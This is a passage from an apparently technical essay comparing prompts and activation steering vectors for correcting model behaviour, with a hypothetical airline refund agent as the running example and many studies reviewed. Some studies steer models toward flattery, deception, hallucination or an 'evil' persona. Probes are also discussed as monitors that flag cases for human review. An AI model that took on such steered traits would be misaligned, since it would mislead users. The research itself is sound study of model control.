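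The comparison gave the vectors an advantage, since the researchers tried 14 strengths for each concept and kept the best. But including a concept in a response is different from resisting a pleading customer. A newer benchmark, SteerEval, is closer to that problem. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests personality, sentiment and language style at three levels of detail. For example, a broad target might be to express autonomy, a more specific one to express it through one's own choices, and the most specific one to use the word "self-authored". The table shows harmonic means for Gemma-2-9B, now on a scale from 0 to 4, averaged over the three areas.

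| Method | Broad target | Particular way of expressing it | Exact words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| Average-difference vector | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Trained vector | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

The vectors did as well as the prompts on broad targets, which are most like the tendencies discussed here. Most of prompting's overall lead came from requests for exact words. But on the other two models, a prompt with three examples beat the best vector on broad targets, by about 0.3 points on Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.5 points on Llama-3.1-8B.

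*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) gives a stronger case for steering vectors. It measured control and quality separately in summaries written by thirteen open models. For news summaries by a one-billion-weight Llama model, average sentiment was −0.08 with a neutral prompt, where 1 is fully positive. A prompt encouraging optimism raised it to 0.27. A steering vector raised it to 0.20 at normal strength and 0.79 at double strength.

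For larger models, prompts and steering vectors gave about equal control. Prompts barely affected the quality of the summary, but strong steering caused the models to repeat themselves and invent facts, such as happy events that were not in the article. Using a strong vector to correct a tendency could therefore introduce false information.

Combining the vector with a matching prompt made a weaker vector sufficient. In Gemma 12B, changing sentiment by about 0.5 took a vector strength of 1.5 without the prompt and a strength of 0.5 with it. Braun and colleagues found that the combination gave the best balance between control and quality at moderate strengths. At higher strengths, the combination damaged the summaries more than the vector alone did.

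Steering vectors may do worse than prompts partly because they apply the same strength at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, ran the same response through a model with and without a steering prompt and subtracted the activations. The prompt had a strong effect on some tokens and almost none on others. They then trained vectors whose strength varied with the activations at each token. These compared well with prompting on two of three benchmarks, including the one by Wu and colleagues.

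All these comparisons use open models of at most 70 billion weights, because adding a vector requires access to the activations, so they can't show how the methods compare on the strongest closed models. In two of the studies, though, prompting improved more than steering as models got larger, and *One Token Can Be Enough* (October 2026) still describes prompting as competitive with common steering methods when output quality is taken into account. Prompting is also much easier to try first.

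### Where prompts stop working

A model can fail to follow an instruction that is in its context. DeepSeek V3 followed the false document in 71% of cases even after being told to use its own knowledge. Similarly, some of the fictional airline's agents had the rule but still paid ineligible callers. If a clearer instruction doesn't stop these agents, they need a different repair.

A separate problem is that an instruction may lose its effect in a long context. A prompt influences later text only through attention, the operation by which a model draws on earlier tokens, so other text can compete with it. An instruction to stay firm, for example, has to affect a refund decision many turns later, when nobody mentions it and the customer's pleas are the most recent text. Strong models can now find facts in very long texts. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), GPT-5 and a Gemini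 3 model scored close to 100% on questions that required combining two facts from synthetic texts of up to a million characters. Such results don't measure whether an instruction keeps its effect, because a question directs the model to the facts it needs. An engineer can test for this by having the same customer plead at the second turn and at the fiftieth, and then checking whether repeating the instruction just before the decision helps.

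A prompt works only while it is in the context, so someone has to supply the current refund policy again in every conversation. They usually do this with a search system, which can return the wrong document or none. An agent can save the policy in its notes, but it may ignore them later.

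## What a steering vector can and cannot add

An engineer can add a steering vector at every step of a conversation, however long the context, which makes vectors attractive for an agent that becomes less firm after fifty turns. But the vector is the same for every customer, so it can repair only some failures.

### Making a vector and adding it

Suppose an airline wants a vector for firmness. An engineer writes instructions that tell the model to hold to a rule when a customer pleads, and opposite instructions that tell it to give way. The model answers the same questions under both. The vector is again a difference of average activations at one layer, here over all the words of all the answers:

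v = average activations in firm answers − average activations in yielding answers

Anything the two sets share, such as the topic of refunds, appears in both averages and largely cancels. If three of the layer's several thousand numbers average (2, 5, 1) in the firm answers and (1, 5, 3) in the yielding ones, the corresponding numbers in the vector v are (1, 0, −2). The engineer can then drop the instructions and add m·v, where m is the strength, to that layer's activations at each token. A negative m pushes the model towards yielding.

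Steering takes some tuning in practice. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) made vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as a formal tone or rhyme. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the instructions and questions, and the models to be steered wrote the answers. A judge model discarded answers that did not match their instruction. For each vector, Subbiah et al. then tried two layers and a range of strengths, and kept the setting that expressed the preference most clearly while the text still scored at least 75 out of 100 for coherence.

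The method works only if the model will write both answers that show the trait and answers that don't. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried to make an "evil" vector for gpt-oss-20b, but the model refused to write evil examples, so they had none to average. A vector taken from a fine-tuned variant of the same model worked on the original. Failing to make a vector is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the tendency.

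### Steering as a change in the odds

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that prompts and vectors change the same quantity, the odds that a model behaves according to some concept. These odds are the probability that it does divided by the probability that it doesn't. In their Bayesian model, a vector shifts the prior odds, which describe the model's inclination before it has seen any evidence, and examples in the prompt add evidence. On a logarithmic scale the two effects add up:

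log odds = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the log odds with no vector and no examples, m is the vector's strength, a is the effect of one unit of strength, and N is the number of examples in the prompt. The constants γ and α describe how quickly the evidence accumulates, and each example adds less than the one before.

If a model shows a behaviour 1% of the time, the odds of that behaviour are 1 to 99. A steering vector that adds 3 to the log odds multiplies the odds by e³, or about 20, making them about 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%. If examples in the prompt add another 3, the probability rises to 80%, and a further 3 raises it to 99%. These three equal additions raise the probability by 16, 63 and 18 percentage points, so a small increase in steering strength can change behaviour suddenly when the probability is near 50%.

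To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues asked models whether they would say certain statements, and gave them up to 128 earlier answers in the voice of a psychopath, a narcissist or another persona. They also varied the strength of a steering vector for the same persona, fitted the formula's constants, and predicted the models' behaviour at strengths left out of the fit. The correlation between prediction and behaviour averaged 0.98 across five personas for Llama-3.1-8B, and was about as high for two other small models and for Llama-3.1-70B.

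This is a very good fit for so simple a formula, but the test was fairly easy because many of the strengths were only 0.1 apart, so a strength left out of the fit was often close to others that were included. The formula also describes averages over many questions, and almost all the tasks required a yes-or-no answer. The one exception, in which the models learned to swap the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences, gave a correlation of 0.96. At large strengths the formula fails, and the answers drift towards an even split however many examples the prompt contains. In another model, Phi-4-mini, the vectors had no clear effect.

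The fit can't show that a vector changes the prior rather than adding evidence, because the terms add and both interpretations give the same predictions. For repair, the important point is that a·m is the same for every input. The table shows what this would mean for the refund agent, using invented probabilities and a vector that adds 3 to the log odds of refusing.

| Agent and customer | Refuses without the vector | Refuses with the vector |
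|---|---|---|
| Has the policy; customer is owed a refund | 0.1% | 2% |
| Has the policy; customer is not owed one, but pleads | 30% | 90% |
| Lacks the policy; customer is owed a refund | 10% | 69% |
| Lacks the policy; customer is not owed one | 10% | 69% |

If the agent has the policy, it already treats the two customers differently, and the vector raises its refusal rate for each from a different starting point. The agent now refuses most of the pleading customers, but it also wrongly refuses 2% of those who are owed a refund. This is a reasonable repair for a failure of tendency. Without the policy, the agent has no basis for treating the customers differently, and the vector makes it refuse both more often.

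### Why a vector chosen without the answer cannot supply it

The last two rows illustrate a more general argument. Suppose a model has to state an airline's refund window, and neither its weights nor its context contains any information about this airline. Half of all airlines allow 24 hours, 30% allow 48 hours and 20% allow seven days. The model does best by always guessing "24 hours", which is right half the time.

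Now add a vector that somebody chose without regard to this airline's window. The model's answer depends on its weights, its context, the vector and perhaps chance, and all of these together are unrelated to the right answer. If A is the model's answer and Y is the right one, then

P(A = Y) = Σ P(A = y) · P(Y = y) ≤ max P(Y = y)

where y runs over the possible windows. The sum is a weighted average of the three shares, 50%, 30% and 20%, and an average can't exceed its largest member. No such vector can make the model right more than half the time. If the weights or the context contain a partial clue, the same argument holds with the best guess given that clue.

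The limit applies to the average over many airlines, so a vector may produce the right window for a single airline by luck. Steering can also raise accuracy up to the limit. A model that always answered "seven days" would be right 20% of the time, and a vector that made it always answer "24 hours" would raise this to 50% without adding information about any particular airline. A rise in accuracy after steering therefore does not by itself show that the vector supplied a fact.

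Each of the argument's premises can fail in practice. The easiest premise to check is that the context lacks the answer, because someone can read the context.

Steering can bring out facts stored in a model's weights, and it is hard to establish that the weights lack an answer. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) made vectors by subtracting activations on bare questions from activations on questions preceded by solved examples. A vector for naming capitals made Llama-3.1-8B give the right capital in up to 88% of cases, and in 67% on average over eight wordings. The model received the same vector whether the question was about France or Japan. When Nadaf used the model's output step to convert vectors like this one into words, hardly any of the top words were correct answers. The capitals almost certainly came from the weights, and the vector worked like an instruction to name them.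 Across the study's twelve tasks, steering worked best where the model already did well without it, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87.

The vector can accidentally depend on the answer. If every firm answer mentions a 24-hour limit and no yielding answer does, the limit doesn't cancel, and the vector may contain some trace of it. Tuning the vector's strength can also introduce the answer. Suppose three strengths make the model give three different refund windows, and the engineer keeps the strength that gives the right one. The model will now answer this question correctly every time, because the engineer used the answer to choose the strength. The engineer should therefore test the vector on facts that weren't used to make or tune it.

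### Vectors made from the answer

A list of a few thousand numbers is large enough to contain a refund policy, so size is not the obstacle to adding one with a steering vector. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) kept the weights of several models fixed and trained a separate vector for each of many texts. They placed the vector before the text, in the position of a single input token, and adjusted it until the model could predict the text from it. With one such vector, Llama-3.1-8B correctly predicted at least 99% of 1,568 tokens when given the true text before each one.

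The model wasn't recalling these texts from its training. It did equally well on fan fiction published after October 2024 as on old books, and it could still reproduce 792 tokens of randomly chosen words. In principle, a vector of d numbers with b bits each can specify at most

L = d·b / log₂V

tokens from a vocabulary of V. A vector of 2,048 numbers with 16 bits each contains 32,768 bits, and a token from a vocabulary of 128,256 takes about 17, so the limit is 1,931 tokens. Llama-3.2-1B, which uses vectors of this size, managed 512.

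Kuratov and colleagues trained an input to the model, whereas a steering vector changes its activations. Subramani, Suresh and Peters had earlier done something similar with activations in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022). For each of many sentences, they trained a vector of up to 768 numbers to make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, write that sentence when they added the vector to its activations. This worked almost perfectly at the middle layers, even when they added the vector only at the first token, but mostly failed just before the output step.

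These results are consistent with the argument above, because the researchers trained each vector on the text it had to reproduce. But they show that the limit comes from how a vector is made. A vector made by averaging over firm and yielding answers does not contain the refund window unless those answers include it. An engineer who has the policy could train a vector to hold it, but pasting the policy into the prompt would be easier. It is also unclear how useful such a vector would be, because both studies tested whether a model could recite a text, which is easier than using it to decide whether a particular customer is owed a refund.

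A difference of averages can also make a model give a chosen answer. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) steered prompts whose right answer was London towards Paris, and Gemma-2-2B completed "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". An engineer who knew the refund window could perhaps make a "24 hours" vector in the same way. But the vector would push every reply towards "24 hours", including replies about baggage, so the engineer would have to switch it on only for questions about the refund window.

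### Marie Curie by prompt and by vector

The study by Bas and Novak is the most direct attempt to compare steering on dispositions with steering on knowledge. They made vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, each from 200 examples, and added them at layer 15. A judge model scored how clearly the responses showed each behaviour on a scale from 0 to 100. For comparison, they described the role to the same model in a prompt.

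| Type of behaviour | Score with steering | Score with a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as flattery or deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Characters, such as a pirate or a vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The remaining category, formatting, gave mixed results. Steering produced double spacing fairly well but often did worse than a prompt at producing capital letters.

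Bas and Novak conclude that steering can adjust how a model speaks but can't inject what it needs to know. The scores don't establish the second half of this conclusion. When prompted, the model scored 89.1 on public figures, so it must already have known a good deal about people like Marie Curie. The low steering score shows that the vectors were bad at bringing this knowledge out. It says little about whether a vector can add a fact that the model lacks, because the study didn't test any such facts. (One caption in the paper names a different Llama model as the prompted one, but the main text is clear that it was the same model.)

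To test whether a steering vector can add facts the model lacks, researchers could invent a scientist and write her biography. They could make one vector from answers the model gives with the biography in its context, and another from answers it gives in the voice of a generic scientist. If only the first vector let the model answer questions about her life, that vector would have carried some of the biography. The researchers would need to leave some of the tested facts out of the answers used to make the vector, so they could tell whether the model was using the biography or repeating phrases from those answers.

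Steering's advantage on dispositions is also less certain than it appears from the table. The leads of 2.9 and 1.9 points are small, and the paper gives no margin of error for them. Steered responses were also much less relevant and coherent. Their average relevance to the question was 44.0, compared with 78.6 for prompted Llama and 82.4 for a prompted GPT-4 model, and coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3. A response can therefore score highly for extraversion while ignoring what the user asked. These averages cover all trials and probably include vectors much stronger than anyone would use, since relevance and coherence approached zero at the highest strengths. A well-tuned vector should do less damage, but the paper doesn't report how well steering works on each type of behaviour when relevance and coherence are kept acceptable.

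Bas and Novak's experiments also differ from repair because they only increased the behaviours. Their vectors raised hallucination scores by more than 60 points over prompting, which is useful to know for security, but a repair would need to lower those scores. Bigelow and colleagues provide better evidence that the same vector can also reduce a tendency, because applying it at negative strength made the models less likely to answer in line with a persona.

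The paper announces a comparison with fine-tuning but gives no results for it. All the steering results come from one layer of one small model, and the choice of layer may have especially disadvantaged the public figures.

### Predicting whether a vector will work

Billa used the logit lens to measure how the layer affects steering. A model's output step normally turns only the last layer's activations into words. The logit lens applies that step to an earlier layer's activations, which shows what word the model would produce if it stopped there. For each layer, Billa calculated the share of prompts on which the right word ranked first.

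If this share was high in at least one layer, steering towards that kind of answer usually worked. Across 24 concepts, each with two possible answers, the highest share in any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect, depending on the model. Some of this correlation comes from concepts where both the share and the effect were close to zero. Among concepts with a share above 10%, the correlation was about 0.5 on two of the five models and 0.84 to 0.93 on the other three.

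Bas and Novak added all their vectors at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, near the middle of its 32 layers, and that layer may suit personality traits better than facts. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the logit lens found none of the right answers at layer 15 for any of Billa's five families of questions, which included geography and arithmetic. Steering towards Paris had no effect at layer 13 but worked at layer 22. By contrast, a vector for refusing requests worked at the middle layer of a small Llama model. Billa's questions had one-word answers, and playing Marie Curie is a very different task, so these findings are a reason to repeat Bas and Novak's comparison at later layers, but they don't explain its result.

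The method is less reliable for choosing the layer. It picked the best layer, or one almost as good, for four of the five families. But for geography, the family closest to stored facts, the logit lens indicated layer 25, where the vector had 0.1% of the effect it had at layer 22.

Nadaf's results show that a vector can also work when the logit lens doesn't find the right answer. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although the right answer was almost never among the lens's ten most likely words at any layer. Nadaf had expected steering to fail in such cases. The lens found the answer but steering failed in only three combinations. For capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, the lens found the answer to less than 6% of questions, and this vector worked best when added early, on average around layer 6 or 7.

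The two studies probably disagree because they used different kinds of vector. Billa's vectors push towards one particular answer, such as "Paris", which may be why they work best in late layers, where the activations already line up with output words. Nadaf's vectors make the model carry out a task, such as naming the capital of whatever country is in the question, and the later layers still have to compute the answer. A firmness vector is more like the second kind, because the right reply depends on what the customer says, so a low reading on the logit lens would be a poor reason to reject it. Nadaf's steering scores are somewhat inflated because they use the best layer and strength found for each task.

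Bas and Novak found that a clearer contrast between the two sets of examples did not give a better steering vector. Across their 50 behaviours, the correlation between the distance separating the sets and steering success was −0.05. For the vegan persona, the one behaviour they plotted in detail, using more examples let them steer more strongly before the text became incoherent, so collecting more examples may be more useful than searching for more extreme ones.

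Whether steering succeeds also depends on its strength and on the prompt. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 1.4 million steered responses from three models of 1.7 to 3 billion weights, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts. Depending on the model and the method, only 11 to 23% of responses showed the concept and still answered the prompt coherently. An engineer should expect a higher success rate, because the total includes many strengths that were obviously too weak or too strong. But the range of strengths that worked varied considerably between concepts, and somewhat less between prompts. Using one strength for every customer may therefore be too weak for some conversations and too strong for others.

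Fan and colleagues could partly predict from the first six tokens whether a steered response would show too little of the concept, succeed, or become incoherent. They compared the activations with and without the vector over those tokens and trained a classifier on the comparison. It scored about 0.7, where 1 is perfect, on concepts it had not seen in training. An engineer could use it to discard bad steering strengths without generating and judging whole responses.

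Steering may also have little room to improve a trait that the model already shows. Zeng and colleagues measured 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Nine were traits of agents, such as being resourceful, goal-oriented and ethical. Both models scored at least 70 out of 100 on all nine without steering, and the vectors added only 2 to 4 points on average. The largest gains were on traits that the models normally avoid, such as exaggeration, hallucination and flattery.

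Agents may still have bad tendencies to repair. The model was asked how it would proceed in some situation, and it could describe ethical conduct but still pay the pleading customer. A tester should measure the refund agent's firmness in conversations where it has to decide whether to give the refund.

### New tasks, several vectors and different strengths

A vector that works on the questions used to make it may not work on other tasks. Subbiah and colleagues made their vectors from short questions, such as how to improve at public speaking, and then used them on emails and summaries. Many preferences became much weaker, especially in summaries. A few became stronger, including the preference for writing in the style of a tweet. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, because the two settings used different judge models and scales. Still, an airline shouldn't assume that a vector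 made from single questions about firmness will work in a long conversation with tool calls.

Some preferences were hard to steer even on the original questions. In both models tested, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, steering worked well for bullet points, a formal tone and step-by-step structure, but badly for rhyme and screenplay format. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for styles that models often use anyway and that affect the whole text. Rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines, but a fixed vector has the same strength at every word.

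An agent usually needs more than one tendency. The airline might want its agent to be firm, polite and willing to ask questions. When Subbiah and colleagues applied two vectors at once, the average score for the two preferences was 16 to 40 points lower than when they applied each vector alone. They tried five ways of combining the vectors, including adding them at different layers and removing the part that one vector shared with the other. The methods that kept the text most coherent generally made the preferences less evident in it. With four vectors, most methods no longer produced the preferences at all.

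Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B. Two traits could cancel each other when the model showed neither by default, but this never happened when it already showed one of them. Adding firmness to a model that is already polite may therefore leave its politeness mostly intact. They applied every vector at the highest strength they had tested, so combinations at lower strengths might work better.

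The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent each trait as a direction. It predicts that a longer vector in the same direction gives more of the same trait and that adding two vectors gives both traits, so these problems would be surprising if it were true. Bigelow and colleagues rely on it to derive their formula. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives counterexamples to both predictions. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths, and one of those tasks is writing responses with negative sentiment. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third task.

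Hewitt trained his vectors to behave strangely, but he rejects the objection that an ordinary difference of averages might not behave this way. He argues that an average of activations is no more natural than a trained vector, and that trained vectors generally steer better. He asks anyone who thinks the distinction matters to define "natural" precisely and show that the definition rules out his examples. He also accepts that models may treat some directions linearly.

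His examples prove that a model can respond to one direction in very different ways, but they don't show how often this happens with vectors that engineers make for other purposes. Bigelow and colleagues' results suggest that averages are fairly predictable at moderate strengths, at least for yes-or-no questions about a persona. An engineer can use that as a starting point, but shouldn't infer the effect of a strength of 4 from tests at 1 and 2, or the combined effect of two vectors from tests of each alone.

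The argument about missing facts holds whether or not the model responds linearly to the vector, as long as the vector is unrelated to the answer. But Hewitt's first example makes the warning about tuning more serious. If one vector can produce four behaviours at four strengths, an engineer can put information into the model just by searching for the strength that gives the right answer.

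## Steering when the right answer is already inside the model

A model that fails to use information it already contains does not need new information. If a probe can read the right answer from the model's activations, an engineer might hope to steer those activations until the model gives that answer.

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to draw out right answers already inside a model by steering. It pushed a model's activations along directions associated with truthfulness as the model wrote, and the answers became more truthful. Later results have been mixed. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) counts this method among the successes of steering, along with vectors for refusal and sentiment. But it also cites later work in which the effects of steering varied widely across 36 models, and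 other work in which steering failed once a model had committed to a line of reasoning. In the *HACK* study of factual errors, a steering vector corrected, at best, about a fifth of the errors on facts the model had learned.

### Hazards that a probe detects and the model misses

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested the idea on medical triage, the job of spotting patients who need urgent help. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, 400 patient cases labelled by physicians. A hazard, such as an overdose or a dangerous drug interaction, was present in 144 cases, and the other 256 were benign. The model replied in free text, and a program searched each reply for words that signal urgency. By this measure, the model detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%) and raised a false alarm on 40 benign cases.

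The researchers then trained probes on the model's activations as it read the cases. The best probe separated hazards from benign cases with an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 98.2%. This means a random hazard had a 98.2% chance of scoring higher than a random benign case, compared with 50% for guessing.

Basu and colleagues subtract one figure from the other and report a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does. The two figures measure different things, though. AUROC describes a ranking, while a detection rate depends on how readily the model raises the alarm. A fairer comparison holds the probe to the model's own false-alarm rate f, which is 40/256, or 15.6%. If the probe detects a share t of the hazards at that rate, its AUROC can be at most

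AUROC ≤ f·t + (1 − f)

because the share detected can't exceed t at lower false-alarm rates, or 1 at higher ones. For an AUROC of 0.982, t must be at least 0.88. The probe would therefore catch at least 88% of the hazards where the model caught 45%, which is still a large gap.

Both of those numbers are open to doubt because the program missed advice phrased in the third person, such as telling someone to contact the patient's doctor. A refined version raised the model's measured detection rate to 72.9%, so the original program may have misclassified the replies for about half of the 79 "missed" hazards.

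The probe may also have learned to recognise who wrote each case. Physicians wrote half of the cases for the study, and the other half were real patient messages. The physician-written half contained 132 of the 144 hazards but only 68 of the 256 benign cases. A classifier that could only tell the two halves apart would reach an AUROC of about 83% without using any medical information. Even at layer 3, close to the input, the probe scored 95.4%, as we would expect if it relied partly on wording. Scoring the probe on the physician-written cases alone would be a better test.

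### Trying to correct the missed hazards

Basu and colleagues tried four interventions. Two added a vector to Qwen's activations, equal to the average activation for detected hazards minus the average for missed ones. The third used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of features, many of which people can interpret. The fourth used a different model, Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts that an engineer can set by hand.

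| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Vector at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Vector at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Twenty learned features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Steerling-8B, hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B, random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

The best method corrected a net 15 missed hazards and left 60 uncorrected. Its direction probably mattered, since at strength 5 a random vector corrected 3 hazards and lost 9. But at strength 1 the random vector did about as well as the real one, and the researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random vector at strength 10. These counts also leave out the benign cases. A vector that made the model flag hazards more often, whether or not they were present, would also correct missed hazards, so a tester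 would need to count the extra false alarms.

Basu and colleagues found 3,695 learned features that differed between hazards and benign cases. They set the top twenty to their average level in detected hazards, and then to twice that level. Oddly, no case changed at either level. Setting random features also changed none. They suggest that later layers compensated for the change. The change may also have been too small, because about 1,455 features were active at each token, or it may not have taken effect at all. Ruling out that last possibility would require showing that the same code can change the output when it should.

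### Medical questions the model usually gets right

Liu's study includes such a check. A vector for refusing requests, added with the same code, did change the model's behaviour. The study mainly examines a cleaner case of a failure of use. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 10,178 medical exam questions ten times each. Liu calls a wrong answer "overthinking" if it is longer than 200 tokens and the model got the same question right in at least six of the ten attempts. More than 99% of wrong answers were that long, so in practice the label applies to wrong answers on questions the model usually gets right. These errors made up 31% of all wrong answers.

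A probe on the activations at the end of each answer separated overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, a weak result given that always guessing the larger group would score 66.7%. A second probe distinguished overthinking errors from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy. These probes detect that an answer has gone wrong, mostly after the fact, but they don't identify the right answer. A probe that Liu trained on the activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, scored 54.4%, where chance was 50%.

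Liu then tried 29 steering configurations on 1,273 test questions. Some used the average difference between correct and overthinking answers, and others used the probe's own direction, several layers at once or several directions at once. None reliably improved accuracy. Vectors matched to the type of error changed accuracy by −0.2 points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to +2.4). Nine configurations on Qwen2.5-7B also failed to improve accuracy.

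A gain of a point or two is still possible. Liu argues that 29 results near zero practically rule out a gain of 2.5 points, but the 29 configurations share a model, a set of questions and often similar vectors, so they are not independent tests. In the conditions that Liu re-ran to examine the full text, steering did change 38 to 56% of the answers and shifted them towards one of the multiple-choice options.

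### Why the vector did not help

Liu's explanation is that the direction associated with the failure overlaps with the computation the model needs for the task. About 88% of the overthinking vector lies along the general difference between correct and incorrect answers. The refusal vector, which worked, had close to zero overlap.

Steering along the direction shared with correctness lowered accuracy by 12.1 points, even though the overlap might suggest it would help. One plausible reason is that an average over thousands of correct answers doesn't contain the step that any particular question needs, so adding it to every question disturbs the reasoning without supplying that step.

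To test the overlap, Liu removed the overthinking direction from the activations instead of adding to it. If d is the direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the list of activations, then

h′ = h − (d·h)d

where d·h measures how far h points along d. With h = (3, 4) and d = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). If d did nothing except cause the failure, removing it should have raised accuracy. Instead, accuracy fell by 3.6 points, with 131 answers corrected and 177 spoiled. Removing ten random directions, one at a time, changed accuracy by +0.3 points on average.

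This is moderately good evidence that the direction matters for the task. The random results had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so the loss was about two standard deviations below their average. A variant that adjusted for the spread of activations within each group lost 2.1 points, which could be chance. (The abstract calls the test LEACE, a more refined method of erasure, but a footnote explains that Liu used the simpler one.)

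Liu also points out that the direction may instead be a necessary part of correct reasoning, not a separate failure signal that happens to overlap with it. The data fit both explanations. Either way, an engineer can't use a fixed vector to change the failure signal without also affecting the reasoning.

Steering may work better when the change to the activations depends on the question. Liu trained a small non-linear network to make this change. It corrected 140 answers but made 104 correct ones wrong, raising accuracy by 2.8 points. This modest gain required training on examples of correct and incorrect answers.

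### Readable signals that do not drive the answer

Removing the signal did harm in Liu's experiment, but in other cases removing a signal that a probe reads easily has almost no effect on the answer.

A language model can state that the Earth orbits the Sun and then deny it when playing Aristotle. *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses truth probes, which are trained to separate true statements from false ones, to study whether such a role changes only the model's output or also what it represents as true. *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026) then tests whether the signal such a probe reads produces the answer.

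Ghosh asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. With this persona, the models labeled 41 to 89% of the falsehoods people believed at the time as true, compared with 3 to 6% without it. The truth probes shifted in the same direction, so an observer might conclude that the persona had changed the models' beliefs and that this change had produced the answers.

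If so, removing the truth directions should have undone most of the persona's effect, but it reduced the effect by only 0 to 13%. Ghosh also trained a probe at the position where the model gives its answer. The probe's readings correlated with the answer at 0.82 to 0.94, yet that signal accounted for only 1 to 18% of the effect.

Suppose the refund agent's activations contain "outside the window" in two places, and later layers use only one of them. A probe on the unused copy will predict the agent's decision very well, but changing that copy will not affect the decision. A probe can use any regularity in the activations, so an accurate probe may not identify anything a steering vector could change to affect the decision. Similarly, in the maze experiments with gpt-oss-20b, a probe could read how settled a move was, but a vector rarely changed the move.

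Ghosh is fairly confident that the effect is real across these models but less sure of the mechanism. The probes were all linear, so they could read only a weighted sum of the activations, and the models may still use a more complicated representation of truth. Still, a correlation of 0.9 between a probe and an answer is not enough to show that changing what the probe reads will change the answer.

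### Voting and abstaining

Repeated sampling corrected many of the errors that Liu's vectors did not. Taking the most common of ten answers raised accuracy on the whole test set by 7.4 points, to 72.7%. This overall gain is the main finding, because a majority vote is guaranteed to correct every overthinking error in the set of answers used to define those errors. By definition, the model got those questions right at least six times out of ten.

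| Method | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Vectors matched to the type of error | −0.2 points |
| Trained non-linear network | +2.8 points |
| Best of ten answers, chosen by a probe | +5.3 points |
| Most common of ten answers | +7.4 points |
| Abstaining on the 40% of questions that a probe rates least reliable | +5.5 points on the rest |

Voting takes ten times as much computation as a single answer. It helps only when the model gives the right answer more often than any one wrong answer, and it corrected 18.6% of the other errors. At least one of the ten answers was right on 94.2% of the questions, so a better way of choosing among them could in principle gain much more than voting did.

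Prompts didn't help with these errors. The best of ten prompt variants raised the score by 0.6 points, which could be chance, and asking the model to criticise and revise its own answer lowered it by 5.9 points.

Abstention uses the probe without changing the model. The model answers once, the probe estimates whether the answer is right, and the system withholds the lowest-scoring answers. When the system answered 60% of the questions, 72.3% of those answers were correct. But the probe's AUROC on the test questions was only 0.61. The reported accuracies imply that about 58% of the withheld answers were also correct, so abstention is useful only if someone else can answer those questions.

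Basu and colleagues suggest a similar use for their probe, as a separate monitor that flags cases for a person to review. If the probe's high score holds up on real messages, this seems much more promising than steering. Similarly, if an airline's agent writes down the right facts but pays anyway, a probe that detects ineligible tickets could stop the payment without changing the agent's decision.

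### Stopping a model from repeating itself

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) reports a very large gain in mathematics from a weight change that works much like steering. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small open model, without writing a training loop. Astra changed about 0.016% of the model's weights.

| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Before | After |
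|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers cut off at the length limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

The last row explains most of the others. The original model kept repeating the same few lines until it reached the 32,768-token limit. Its developers warn about such loops in its documentation, and Astra's prompt mentioned them as a possible problem.

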